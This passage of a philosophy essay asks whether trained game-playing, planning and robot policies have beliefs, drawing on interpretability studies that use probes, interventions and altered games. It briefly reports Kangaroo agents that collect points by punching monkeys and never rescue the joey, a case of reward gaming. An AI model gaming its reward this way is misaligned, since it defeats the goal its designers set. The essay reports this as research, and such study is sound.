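| Pong: the opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

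Blüml and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The comparison with people is a little unfair to the networks, though. The people always played the variation last, when they had had the most practice, and they had 15 minutes to get used to it, whereas the networks couldn't learn anything new. The people were also beginners, and before the change the PPO network scored almost 50 times as much as they did in Breakout. Still, these differences make it hard to explain away a fall in score from 391 to 4 when only a colour changed.

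These failures don't all have the same explanation. In Breakout, turning all the bricks red didn't hurt the PPO network's performance (it scored 413), so it could cope with some changes of colour. When the paddle and ball turned red, it may have failed to detect them. That would be a limit on what the network can recognise, but its states in the ordinary game could still be about the ball, just as a person who can't see a white ball against snow can still have an ordinary concept of a ball.

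In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey. But she also earns points for punching monkeys, and an agent can collect more by staying at the bottom and punching than by climbing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents tended to learn to do this. Once the monkeys are gone, such an agent has nothing to punch, so its score of zero could reflect what it had learned to pursue rather than a mistake about where anything was. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

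Changing a game can reveal that a network fails to recognize something, has an unexpected aim, or has a state that represents something other than what an observer had assumed. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, but in Pong they have more evidence.

### The ball or the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the network controls the paddle on the right and the game's program controls the one on the left. Each side scores a point by getting the ball past the other, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. The final score is the network's points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21.

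Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose decisions people can read. The agents receive a list of objects with their positions, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and then choose a move using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. When the researchers read the tree of an agent that played Pong well, they found that it moved according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

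In Pong, a network can use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball because the game's program makes the paddle follow the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of both over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

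They then made the opponent invisible, although it went on playing as before. Agents that had nearly always won now did no better than random play, whether they used decision trees or were ordinary networks that learned from pixels.

Suppose the network is in a state, P, that makes it move its paddle up. P might represent that the ball is above the network's paddle, or that the opponent's paddle is. The observer can compare these contents as she compared the proposals about the dog and the buried sausage.

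| Version of Pong | Opponent's paddle | Ball | Does moving up help to return the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Above | Above | Yes |
| Ordinary | Below | Below | No |
| Opponent stands still after its shot | Above | Below | No |
| Opponent stands still after its shot | Below | Above | Yes |

In ordinary play, moving up helps when the ball is above and when the opponent's paddle is above, because the two positions are correlated. Observing more ordinary games therefore wouldn't show which of them P represents. In the altered game, the positions are no longer correlated, and success depends on the ball's position. If the opponent has stopped high up and the ball is coming in low, a network that moves up will miss. "The opponent's paddle is above" would then be true although the action fails, so the observer can exclude it as the content of P. By success semantics, P represents the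 ball as being above, and P is false in this case.

This conclusion is compatible with the experiments, which appear to show that the network tracks the paddle, because a state can be about something other than what causes it. For example, a driver who sees only the brake lights of the car in front believes that the car is slowing down. Dretske's theory would probably conflict with success semantics here, as it did about the bird and the red pellets. Someone who ties content to what a state responds to can say that P correctly represents the opponent's paddle and that the network's mistake is to move up when it is in P.

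Even if P is about the ball, there is a reason not to call it a belief. Starzak and Newen require that a believer can combine a piece of information with others, and a network that follows only the opponent's paddle does this poorly. The driver would change her mind if she saw that the car was speeding up with its brake lights stuck on. The network doesn't correct P in this way. When the opponent stands still, it misses the ball even though the ball is in plain view for much of its flight.

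The pixel-based networks' failure doesn't prove that they follow the paddle, because a network that can't cope with a red ball might fail on any unfamiliar screen. The decision tree is more direct evidence, but it comes from a different kind of agent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a case in which the agent moved down and missed the ball after researchers hid the opponent. This fits the idea that it was using the opponent to locate the ball, though one wrong move could have other causes.

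The networks also don't seem to rely on the opponent alone. When the opponent stood still, PPO scored −15, which means it won about six points per game, while random play wins less than one. The human beginners scored about the same as PPO did here, but in the ordinary game.

A player doesn't need this shortcut to play Pong. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents whose input separated the objects from the background, and two versions of these still scored 12 when the opponent stood still. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects their agent received and retrained it. The retrained agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of DQN that learned from recordings of another player with part of the screen masked. The recorded player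 kept checking the opponent's paddle, but the DQN learned to follow only the ball, and it beat the opponent too.

A cleaner test would make the opponent move independently of the ball while both stay visible. The experimenter could then measure which of the two the network's paddle follows, instead of inferring it from the score. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of modifiable Atari games, includes a version of Pong with a randomly moving opponent. If the network's paddle followed that opponent up and down, it would be hard to argue that an unfamiliar image had merely disrupted the network's play.

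### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small area of the screen, record how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the whole picture. Delfosse and colleagues made maps for PPO and DQN players of Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of players that watch the ball and aim past their opponent. Yet the same players couldn't return the ball when the opponent was invisible. The maps may have correctly shown that all three objects affected the output, but they didn't show how much the players depended on the opponent or what they used it for.

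Atrey and colleagues, who found little support for published claims based on saliency maps, also ran experiments on Amidar, a game in which the player travels along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. This is odd because the score doesn't affect where the enemies are. One possible explanation is that Amidar unfolds the same way every time, so a player can use the score to track its progress along a memorised route.

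Atrey and colleagues kept the displayed score fixed, made it count down, reset it to zero every so often, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the network collected, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers were especially damaging. The network was evidently using the score for something. But the maps highlighted the score about equally under all four changes, so nobody could have used them to tell which changes would hurt the network's play.

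The maps also misled observers about the enemies in Amidar. Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the map highlighted it, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. To someone watching, though, enemies seemed to light up as they approached the player, which suggested that the network had learned to notice nearby threats.

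Blurring produces pictures that never occur in the game, so a network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Changing the game's state avoids this problem because the game itself then draws the new screen. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses precise enough to test. For example, someone who sees the ball highlighted in Pong might propose that the network tracks the ball's height and moves its paddle to match. If so, the network should keep returning the ball when the opponent disappears, but this prediction was false for the players that Delfosse and colleagues tested.

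## Networks that plan and remember, and whether their internal states steer action

Changing a game can show what a network's play depends on, but not which internal state is responsible. To find that out, researchers have to intervene on the state itself. If they alter the paddle network's activations until a probe decodes the wrong position for the ball, they have tried to give the network a false belief. Success semantics predicts that the paddle should then go to the wrong side and miss.

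By this criterion, a decoded state counts as a belief only if changing it changes the action in the way its content predicts. A sound test has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the network's activations and score it on new situations.
2. Train a control probe of the same kind on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network. If it scores as well, the first probe's success doesn't show that the network learned anything about the fact.
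3. Alter the activations so that the probe's reading changes, and leave the input alone. In separate trials, make a random change of the same size.
4. Let the network act, and count how often it does what the new reading predicts. It isn't enough for the network to do something different, because random changes can also disrupt behaviour.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, set a similar standard for plans. They say a network "causally represents" a plan if a simple probe can extract its future actions from its activations and if modifying those activations changes the actions to match. They cite earlier research on Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, to argue that decoding alone isn't enough.

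### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network, which carries activations over from each step to the next. The network learned the game over 250 million moves without building an explicit model of it. It does three rounds of computation, or ticks, before each move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers.

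Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Probes given only the 32 numbers for their own square did far better than control probes trained on the raw board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

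These routes grow over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and gave way to a longer one. The researchers also made the network wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. Over those 15 extra ticks, the decoded routes came to predict the network's later behaviour more accurately.

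The intervention used levels designed with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for one of the boxes. Left alone, the network takes the short route. The intervention added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each kind.

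| Layer edited | Player's route: probe's patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe's patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely between patterns. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the network avoid it. But the probe's patterns worked much more often, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

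Bush and colleagues used levels built for the purpose, and results on ordinary difficult levels are weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and edited its internal state only at the square where the player or box currently stood. Edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Edits to the player's direction worked in only 7.1 per cent, although the probe for it was fairly accurate (F1 score 0.72).

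Edits tended to fail when they would push a box against a wall but the rest of the network's plan needed the box away from the wall. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that didn't trap the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suggest that its activations for other squares still contradicted the edited one. A person who acquired one false belief that conflicted with everything else she knew might not act on it for long either, so a failed edit doesn't show that a state plays no part in guiding action.

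Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that earlier probes had relied partly on activations that merely accompany the plan. Their method reads the plan directly from the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "down" channel means a box on that square will go down. Editing the box channels produced a chosen alternative move in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing the player channels did so in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier player probe. The player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which helps explain their lower figure.

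The channels also reveal how the network builds a plan. Activity starts next to the boxes and targets, and learned weights extend it one square at a time into a path, which turns more readily when the way ahead is blocked. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The weights that extend a path encode where each push would leave the box, so they are part of a model of the game, although nobody designed the network to have one.

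The network plays much worse without the plan. When the researchers erased what the 59 planning channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. In another test, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

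In the Sokoban network, the state that passes the probe-and-intervene test is a plan. A plan such as "I'll push this box down" is closer to an intention than to a belief about how things are. The highest intervention score, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that represent just the next move, and a state that only triggers a move is a poor candidate for belief. A high score is therefore not sufficient for belief. Better candidates are the weights that encode where a push leads, which resemble the instrumental belief that Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats, and the states that mark walls and targets. An experimenter could test a wall state by making the network represent a wall on an open square and checking whether its plan avoids that square. She couldn't check whether the same state would serve a different aim, because the network has only one.

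### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It receives a single position and assigns a probability to each legal move, which is enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. On these, a probe predicted the best third move (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) with 92 per cent accuracy.

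To test whether the network uses this information, they ran it on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original position. When that square was the third move's destination, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also recorded the largest effect from any of the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. It averaged only 0.55, which would reduce the same probability to 37 per cent.

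They also found a single connection that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, although it was one of about 1.5 million similar values in the network.

The network clearly depends on what it stores about a later move. But these edits remove or corrupt information about the third move without substituting a different move, so they don't test whether the network would choose a first move to match. By the standard above, the chess result is stronger evidence than a probe with no intervention but weaker than the Sokoban result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also reports that learned priors can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

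### Networks that learn to predict reward

A Sokoban player can see the whole board, but Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied tasks in which important facts are hidden. They asked whether a network trained only to predict reward would come to track a Bayesian belief state.

The first two tasks came from experiments with mice. An odour signals that a drop of liquid will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In Task 1 it always does. In Task 2 it fails to arrive on 10 per cent of trials, so after an odour the mouse can't be sure whether it is waiting for a reward or already waiting for the next trial. Suppose no reward has come by the time when half of them normally would have. The probability that one is still on its way is then:

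P(reward coming | none so far) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

After 2.8 seconds it drops to 0. Hennig and colleagues divided the task into 25 hidden states, each defined by the kind of waiting and how long it had lasted, so the correct belief state is a list of 25 probabilities, one for each hidden state. They trained 12 recurrent networks of 50 units on each task. The networks received only the odours and rewards, and learned only to estimate future reward.

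The researchers then approximated the 25 probabilities as closely as they could with weighted sums of each network's activations. The fit (R²) averaged 0.61 for Task 1 and 0.67 for Task 2, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for the same networks before training. They could also decode the true hidden state from the trained networks almost as well as the correct probabilities allow. In a third task, reward size depended on which of two block types the trial belonged to, and training again made the networks' activations more like the correct belief state.

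Some carefully initialised random networks allowed a good readout of the belief state before any training. A large enough random network responds to its inputs in so many ways that a readout can find almost anything in it, so a good readout alone doesn't show that the network learned to track the belief state. How the activity changed over time was more informative. In Task 2, the correct belief state returns to "between trials" once the last possible moment for a reward has passed, and activity in the trained networks largely did the same. Networks trained on Task 1, where a reward was never missing, took longer. In every trained network, the response to an odour outlasted the response to a reward, as it should. This was not true of the untrained networks.

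Hennig and colleagues also varied network size, from 2 to 100 units. Two units were enough to predict reward accurately, but the smaller networks matched the belief state less well. Predicting reward doesn't require all 25 probabilities, and small networks apparently don't encode them. Hennig and colleagues suggest that a full belief state may be more useful to an animal with several goals, such as finding water when thirsty and food when hungry. Success semantics is also best able to identify beliefs in animals with several goals.

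These results show that the information is present and that reward alone can put it there. But the networks don't act, so the results can't show that the information steers action. The odours and rewards arrive in the same order whatever a network predicts, so it has no actions whose success could give its states content.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that do act on what they remember. The agents had to reach a given point in a simulated house they had never been in. They couldn't see or feel the walls, and sensed only how far they had moved and turned. They still reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time, mostly by following walls. Agents with no memory of earlier steps almost always failed, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand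 steps.

A linear probe predicted from an agent's memory whether its last move had ended in a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. The overlap between the predicted and actual free space, as a share of the area covered by either, was 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained agent that had followed the same path. The researchers found no convincing evidence of a map in the memory of agents with a depth camera.

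They then copied the final memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent, which they put at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0 for efficiency, compared with 62.9 for the first agent, where 100 means always taking the shortest path. The fairer comparison is with second agents given an empty memory or one from an untrained agent, and the real memories beat both by 13 points. The real memories helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start.

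The transplant is an intervention, and it shows that the memory contains information about the house's layout that can guide action. But the second agent had learned in training to use such memories, so its shortcuts don't show that the first agent was using a map. Wijmans and colleagues also transplanted the whole memory. A more specific test would alter an agent's own memory until the decoded floor plan shows a wall across an open doorway, and then check whether the agent makes a detour.

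### Robot controllers

Researchers have decoded similar information from robots that walk without cameras. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) found that a four-legged robot's controller carried information about which feet were touching the ground, the shape of the terrain and any outside disturbance. The paper treats this as a strong indication that the controller uses the information to make decisions, but a decoder trained afterwards can't establish that the controller uses it. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), a two-legged robot's activations formed six clusters as it walked over six kinds of ground. Researchers could also recover the outline of a staircase from the memory of the robot in *SleepWalking* (2026), which is less surprising because the robot's training rewarded reconstructing the terrain.

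In *ForceLDM* (2026), probes on a robot plugging in a USB connector also predicted the main changes in the force on its gripper and, when the connector stuck, the upward movement that would free it. All four findings show that the information is present, but they don't show that it steers the robot.

Other researchers have changed what robots do by editing the robots' activations, but the edited states aren't about the robots' surroundings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies internal patterns for properties such as speed and direction that affect the choice of movement. *RoboIRS* (2026) pushes a policy towards internal states that tend to precede success. Neither edit makes the robot represent a cup as being somewhere it isn't.

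Vision-language-action models come closer to the robot arm and cup discussed earlier. They take in camera images and a written instruction, and produce movements. Because they learn to do this from demonstrations, Butlin's definition might exclude them as agents, as it does a copy of DQN. In the arm example, we assumed that a new instruction would change what the arm went for. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Encoded but Not in Control* by keeping the scene the same and naming a different object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the newly named object in only 0.5 to 13 per cent of trials. In at least 86.5 per cent, they went for the object named in the original instruction. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

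Yet in those two policies, a linear probe could identify the newly named object almost perfectly. The instruction also affected behaviour, since replacing it with a random sentence cut success on one set of tasks from about 97 per cent to 12 per cent or less. But the information about which object was named didn't control which one the arm chose. This is a failure of desire more than of belief. If the arm goes for the same object whichever one the instruction names, an observer can't vary its aim, and she is in the same position as with the Breakout network.

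In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations in the part of such a model that generates movement during one task, then wrote them over that part's activations during another. In simulation, the policy π0.5 reproduced the recorded movement in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, but the figures for two other policies were 57.0 and 52.1 per cent. A real arm performed the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials with one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. It did so in none of 49 trials without the recorded activations, and in one of 48 trials with random activations of the same size.

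They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials with the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. Without those activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

Success semantics gives the recorded state a fairly clear content. The grasp succeeds only if there is something to grasp at the old position, so the state represents that something is there, which became false when the object moved. This is close to what Nanay calls a pragmatic representation, since it specifies where to reach but not what is there. It may be less than that, because Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at every moment of the movement. This is similar to playing back a recording, which can send an arm to the wrong place without representing anything as being there.

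Changing only the decoded position of the object would be a better test for belief, especially if the experimenter also varied the instruction. If the decoded position of a cup were moved to an empty corner of the table, an arm instructed to pick up the cup should reach for that corner. An arm instructed to wipe the table without touching the cup should leave that corner unwiped and knock over the real cup.

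## Whether belief requires thoughts built from recombinable parts

An experimenter who edits the decoded position of a cup assumes that the robot arm's state has separate parts for the cup and its place. But the arm may instead have one state for "cup in the left corner" and an unrelated state for "cup in the right corner", just as a dashboard has separate lamps for low oil and an open door. Some philosophers would deny that such an arm has thoughts, and therefore that it has beliefs.

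### Evans's constraint and his reason for it

Gareth Evans set out the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. Evans pictured the thought that Sally is tall as lying where two series cross, one of thoughts about Sally (that she is tall, short or tired) and one of thoughts about who is tall (Sally, Mary or Fred). Anyone who can have that thought must also be able to have the others in both series, as long as she can think about the people and properties in them.

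Evans's reason, as Grzankowski (2022) explains in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, was that having a thought means exercising several distinct abilities together. To think that Sally is tall, a person uses an ability to think about Sally and an ability to think of someone as tall. The person uses the first ability again to think that Sally is short. If the person could think about Sally only as being tall, there would be no reason to say that they had two abilities rather than one.

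Evans contrasted thought with hearing. To work out where a sound comes from, the brain has to represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but that doesn't mean it can represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees. Grzankowski also mentions the philosopher Martin Davies's example of a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk. The creature's state can be right or wrong, but we have no reason to think that one part of that state represents the hawk.

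Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that the constraint can be very strict or very lenient, depending on what it takes to be able to have a thought, what having one involves, and how many of the possible combinations a thinker must manage. Evans officially required all combinations except odd ones such as "Caesar is prime", but he conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that people meet only approximately. Even ordinary adults probably fail the constraint if it is strict in all three respects, and it excludes almost nothing if it is lenient in all three.

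### Why success conditions don't supply the parts

Success semantics assigns a truth condition to a whole state, so it can't be used to determine whether the state has parts. For example, two dogs might each be able to keep track of three foods and three hiding places. The first dog has six representations, one for each food and one for each place, and combines them in food-place pairs. The second has nine unrelated states, one for each pairing of a food with a place. When either dog is in its state for "bone in the barn", digging in the barn gets it a bone under the same conditions. The same is true of the other eight pairings, so an observer would assign the same nine contents to both dogs.

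The difference would be visible if the second dog had never acquired its ninth state. It might then believe that the bone is in the shed and that the sausage is in the barn, yet be unable to believe that the bone is in the barn. The observer would still be right about the other eight states. The first dog's method also has a growing advantage as foods and places are added. For 20 foods and 50 places, a dog needs 70 representations if it can combine them and 1,000 states if it can't.

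Grzankowski argues that even if contents have parts, a thinker could be related in the right way to the content that a is F and to the content that b is G without having any way to think that b is F. The thinker would also need to be able to think of each thing and property separately, and to have a general ability to combine them. When an observer writes "the bone is in the barn", the separate words are part of her description and may not correspond to anything separate in the dog. Blackburn's version of success semantics explains what the parts of a representation refer to, but only if the representation has parts. Bermúdez thinks that animals' thoughts have parts, but he bases this on what is needed to explain behaviour in different settings, not on utility conditions.

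Recombination is therefore a further requirement that someone could add to success semantics. Whether to add it depends partly on what it would exclude.

### Bees and maps

In *On Being Simple Minded*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that ants and bees have minds. Bees are a promising case because of how they use spatial information. When a forager returns to the hive and dances, the angle of its dance indicates the direction of the flowers and the length of each run indicates their distance. The two vary independently, and bees also dance for pollen and water. It seems that a bee that can represent nectar far to the north can also represent nectar close by to the east, or water to the north.

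Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. According to Clapp and Duhau, Carruthers requires a thinker to be capable of only some of the relevant combinations. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replies that bees don't satisfy the constraint. The dance alone can't show whether they do, because it combines a direction with a distance in a fixed format. Other evidence would be needed to show that a bee can use the same direction in a thought about, say, a wasp.

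Even the lenient version excludes the hawk detector, but a heating system with a sensor in every room passes. It can register the kitchen at 15 degrees and the bedroom at 20, or the reverse. It can combine every room with every temperature, so within its small range it meets even Evans's official version. If heating systems have no beliefs, recombination is not sufficient for belief, though it might still be necessary.

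The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued that thinking with maps has some structure, but less than language does. The parts of a map can be recombined, since the symbol for a pond can go anywhere and the symbol for a barn could take its place. But an ordinary map cannot show that the pond is either behind the barn or across the road, or that every pond has ducks. Starzak and Newen list Camp among the philosophers who think that some animals' beliefs have this kind of format, which would limit the inferences those animals can draw.

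As Clapp and Duhau read Camp, she requires, in addition to recombination, that a creature be able to think a thought independently of any particular stimulus. This would exclude the heating system, because its kitchen sensor registers only its own current temperature. A dog that sets off from the farmhouse for a pond it can't see more plausibly meets this condition.

### Approximate numbers

Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that some mental states used in thinking, not only those in perception, fail to recombine. His best-known example is the sense of approximate number, which lets people, including infants, and many animals judge roughly how many things there are without counting. How reliably it distinguishes two numbers depends on their ratio.

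In *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, Clarke (2023) sets out Beck's argument using Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke's experiment on six-month-old infants. Infants who had got used to seeing 8 dots looked longer when 16 appeared, but not when 12 did. They seemed to need a ratio of at least 1:2 to tell the two numbers apart.

| Numbers | Ratio | Can the infant tell them apart, on Beck's argument? |
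|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 1:2 | Yes |
| 12 and 24 | 1:2 | Yes |
| 12 and 16 | 3:4 | No |

On this argument, an infant can represent 8 as fewer than 16 and 12 as fewer than 24. But it cannot represent 12 as fewer than 16, even though it can represent each number, and this looks like a clear violation of the constraint.

Clarke replies that there is no ratio at which the ability suddenly disappears. Five-year-olds compare 4 with 7 more reliably than 4 with 6, and 4 with 6 more reliably than 4 with 5. In a study by Emily Sanford and Justin Halberda, adults distinguished even 50 from 51 at better than chance over many trials. A model in which accuracy declines smoothly fitted 398 of 410 participants better than a model in which people give up and guess. The infants in the earlier experiment had too few trials to show a weak ability. Someone who was right 52 per cent of the time would need about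 2,400 trials to be clearly distinguishable from someone guessing, and infants often cry or fall asleep during much shorter experiments.

Clarke says that Beck has acknowledged this problem with his argument. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* defends animals differently, arguing that pigeons may lack concepts of exact numbers but could have "numerical-ish" concepts that meet the constraint. So approximate number no longer looks like a good counterexample. But Clarke's reply makes failures harder to interpret, since a creature may do badly on a new combination either because it can't form the thought or because its representations are noisy.

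### Reasons that work in only one context

The psychologist Sarah Boysen let a chimpanzee called Sheba point to one of two dishes of candy. Boysen gave the candy in that dish to another chimpanzee and the rest to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing to the dish with more candy. When Boysen replaced the candy with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately switched to the smaller number and so got the larger reward. When the candy came back, she went back to choosing the larger amount.

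In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley uses the chimpanzee Sheba to illustrate how an animal might have reasons of its own that work only in certain contexts, which Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality". Within such a context, the animal can use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends. But it doesn't meet the generality constraint, which requires being able to take a thought apart and use the pieces anywhere.

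Sheba may have understood the rule all along and just been unable to stop herself from pointing at the sweets. Hurley responds with a later experiment in which chimpanzees chose between a dish of candy and a numeral. If restraint were the difficulty, these mixed pairs should have been especially hard. Three of the chimpanzees did as well with them as with two numerals, but the other two were at chance, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Hurley says her point doesn't depend on the results of such experiments, because she uses them to show what context-bound reasons would look like.

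People's reasoning depends on context too. In a test devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, but 90 to 95 per cent of people choose D alone or D and 3. They do much better when the rule has the same form but requires anyone who takes a benefit to meet a condition. Hurley thinks that people have general concepts but don't always use them, and that what they say can provide evidence of this. We have no such evidence to weigh against the failures of an animal or a game-playing policy.

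### No belief, limited belief or a weaker constraint

Someone who holds to the strict constraint could say that bees and chimpanzees have no beliefs, but this is hard to reconcile with Evans's own concession that people meet the constraint only approximately. Carruthers weakens the constraint until many animals meet it. *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weaker version but does not settle how much recombination is enough. Starzak and Newen treat belief as a matter of degree, so they can allow beliefs whose parts recombine only to some extent.

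The choice between weakening the constraint and accepting limited beliefs is partly a matter of wording. Hurley says she could restate her view by crediting animals with rudimentary concepts instead of none. Success semantics also needs only limited recombination. An observer can work out what the farm dog's state B1 is about even if the dog can't think that the pond is on the roof. It therefore seems best to treat recombination as a matter of degree and to measure how far it goes, which is easier with trained policies than with animals.

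### Holding back some combinations

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to pick up, knock over and wipe around a cup, a saucer and a can. A researcher trains it on six of the nine possible instructions, with each action and each object appearing twice, then tests it on the other three without further training. If the arm has learned a separate routine for each instruction, it has no routine for the new ones. The researcher must also put several objects on the table at once, so that the arm can't succeed by acting on the only object there.

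*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of this kind of generalisation, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which a network learned by reinforcement to follow short written instructions in a simulated room, which it saw from its own viewpoint. The researchers trained it to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When they told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. They then trained it to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. When told to do the same with the others, it put them in the right place more than 90 per cent of the time. The scores were high partly because lifting works the same way in this room whatever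 an object's shape.

Hill and colleagues varied the training to find out what helped. The table gives their networks' success rates. In the putting task shown here, the networks practised putting three objects on the bed and had to do the same with seven others.

| Task | Training condition | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object on the bed | Flat grid, seen whole from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
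| Put an object on the bed | Flat grid, with the view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Put an object on the bed | Three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Find something that is *not* a named object | 6 objects used with "not" | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Find something that is *not* a named object | 40 objects used with "not" | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Find something that is *not* a named object | 100 objects used with "not" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
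| Choose an object by colour and shape | Single still images, no actions | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Choose an object by colour and shape | Agent that moves and looks around | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the grid and the room. Control experiments suggested that this wasn't just because the agent saw less of the grid at once. Performance on "not" depended on the variety of objects used in training. A network that had practised "not" with only six objects scored below 0.50, the score expected from guessing between the two objects in the room. It tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid.

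Agents also seem able to develop this ability without written instructions. In another task, the agent had to collect all the objects of one type from a grid that contained two types. Without instructions, it had to pick an object, see whether it earned a reward, and, if it did, stick to objects of the same colour and shape. Agents trained this way did much better than chance with new pairings of colour and shape. This matters for minimal agents, which can't use language to divide up the world.

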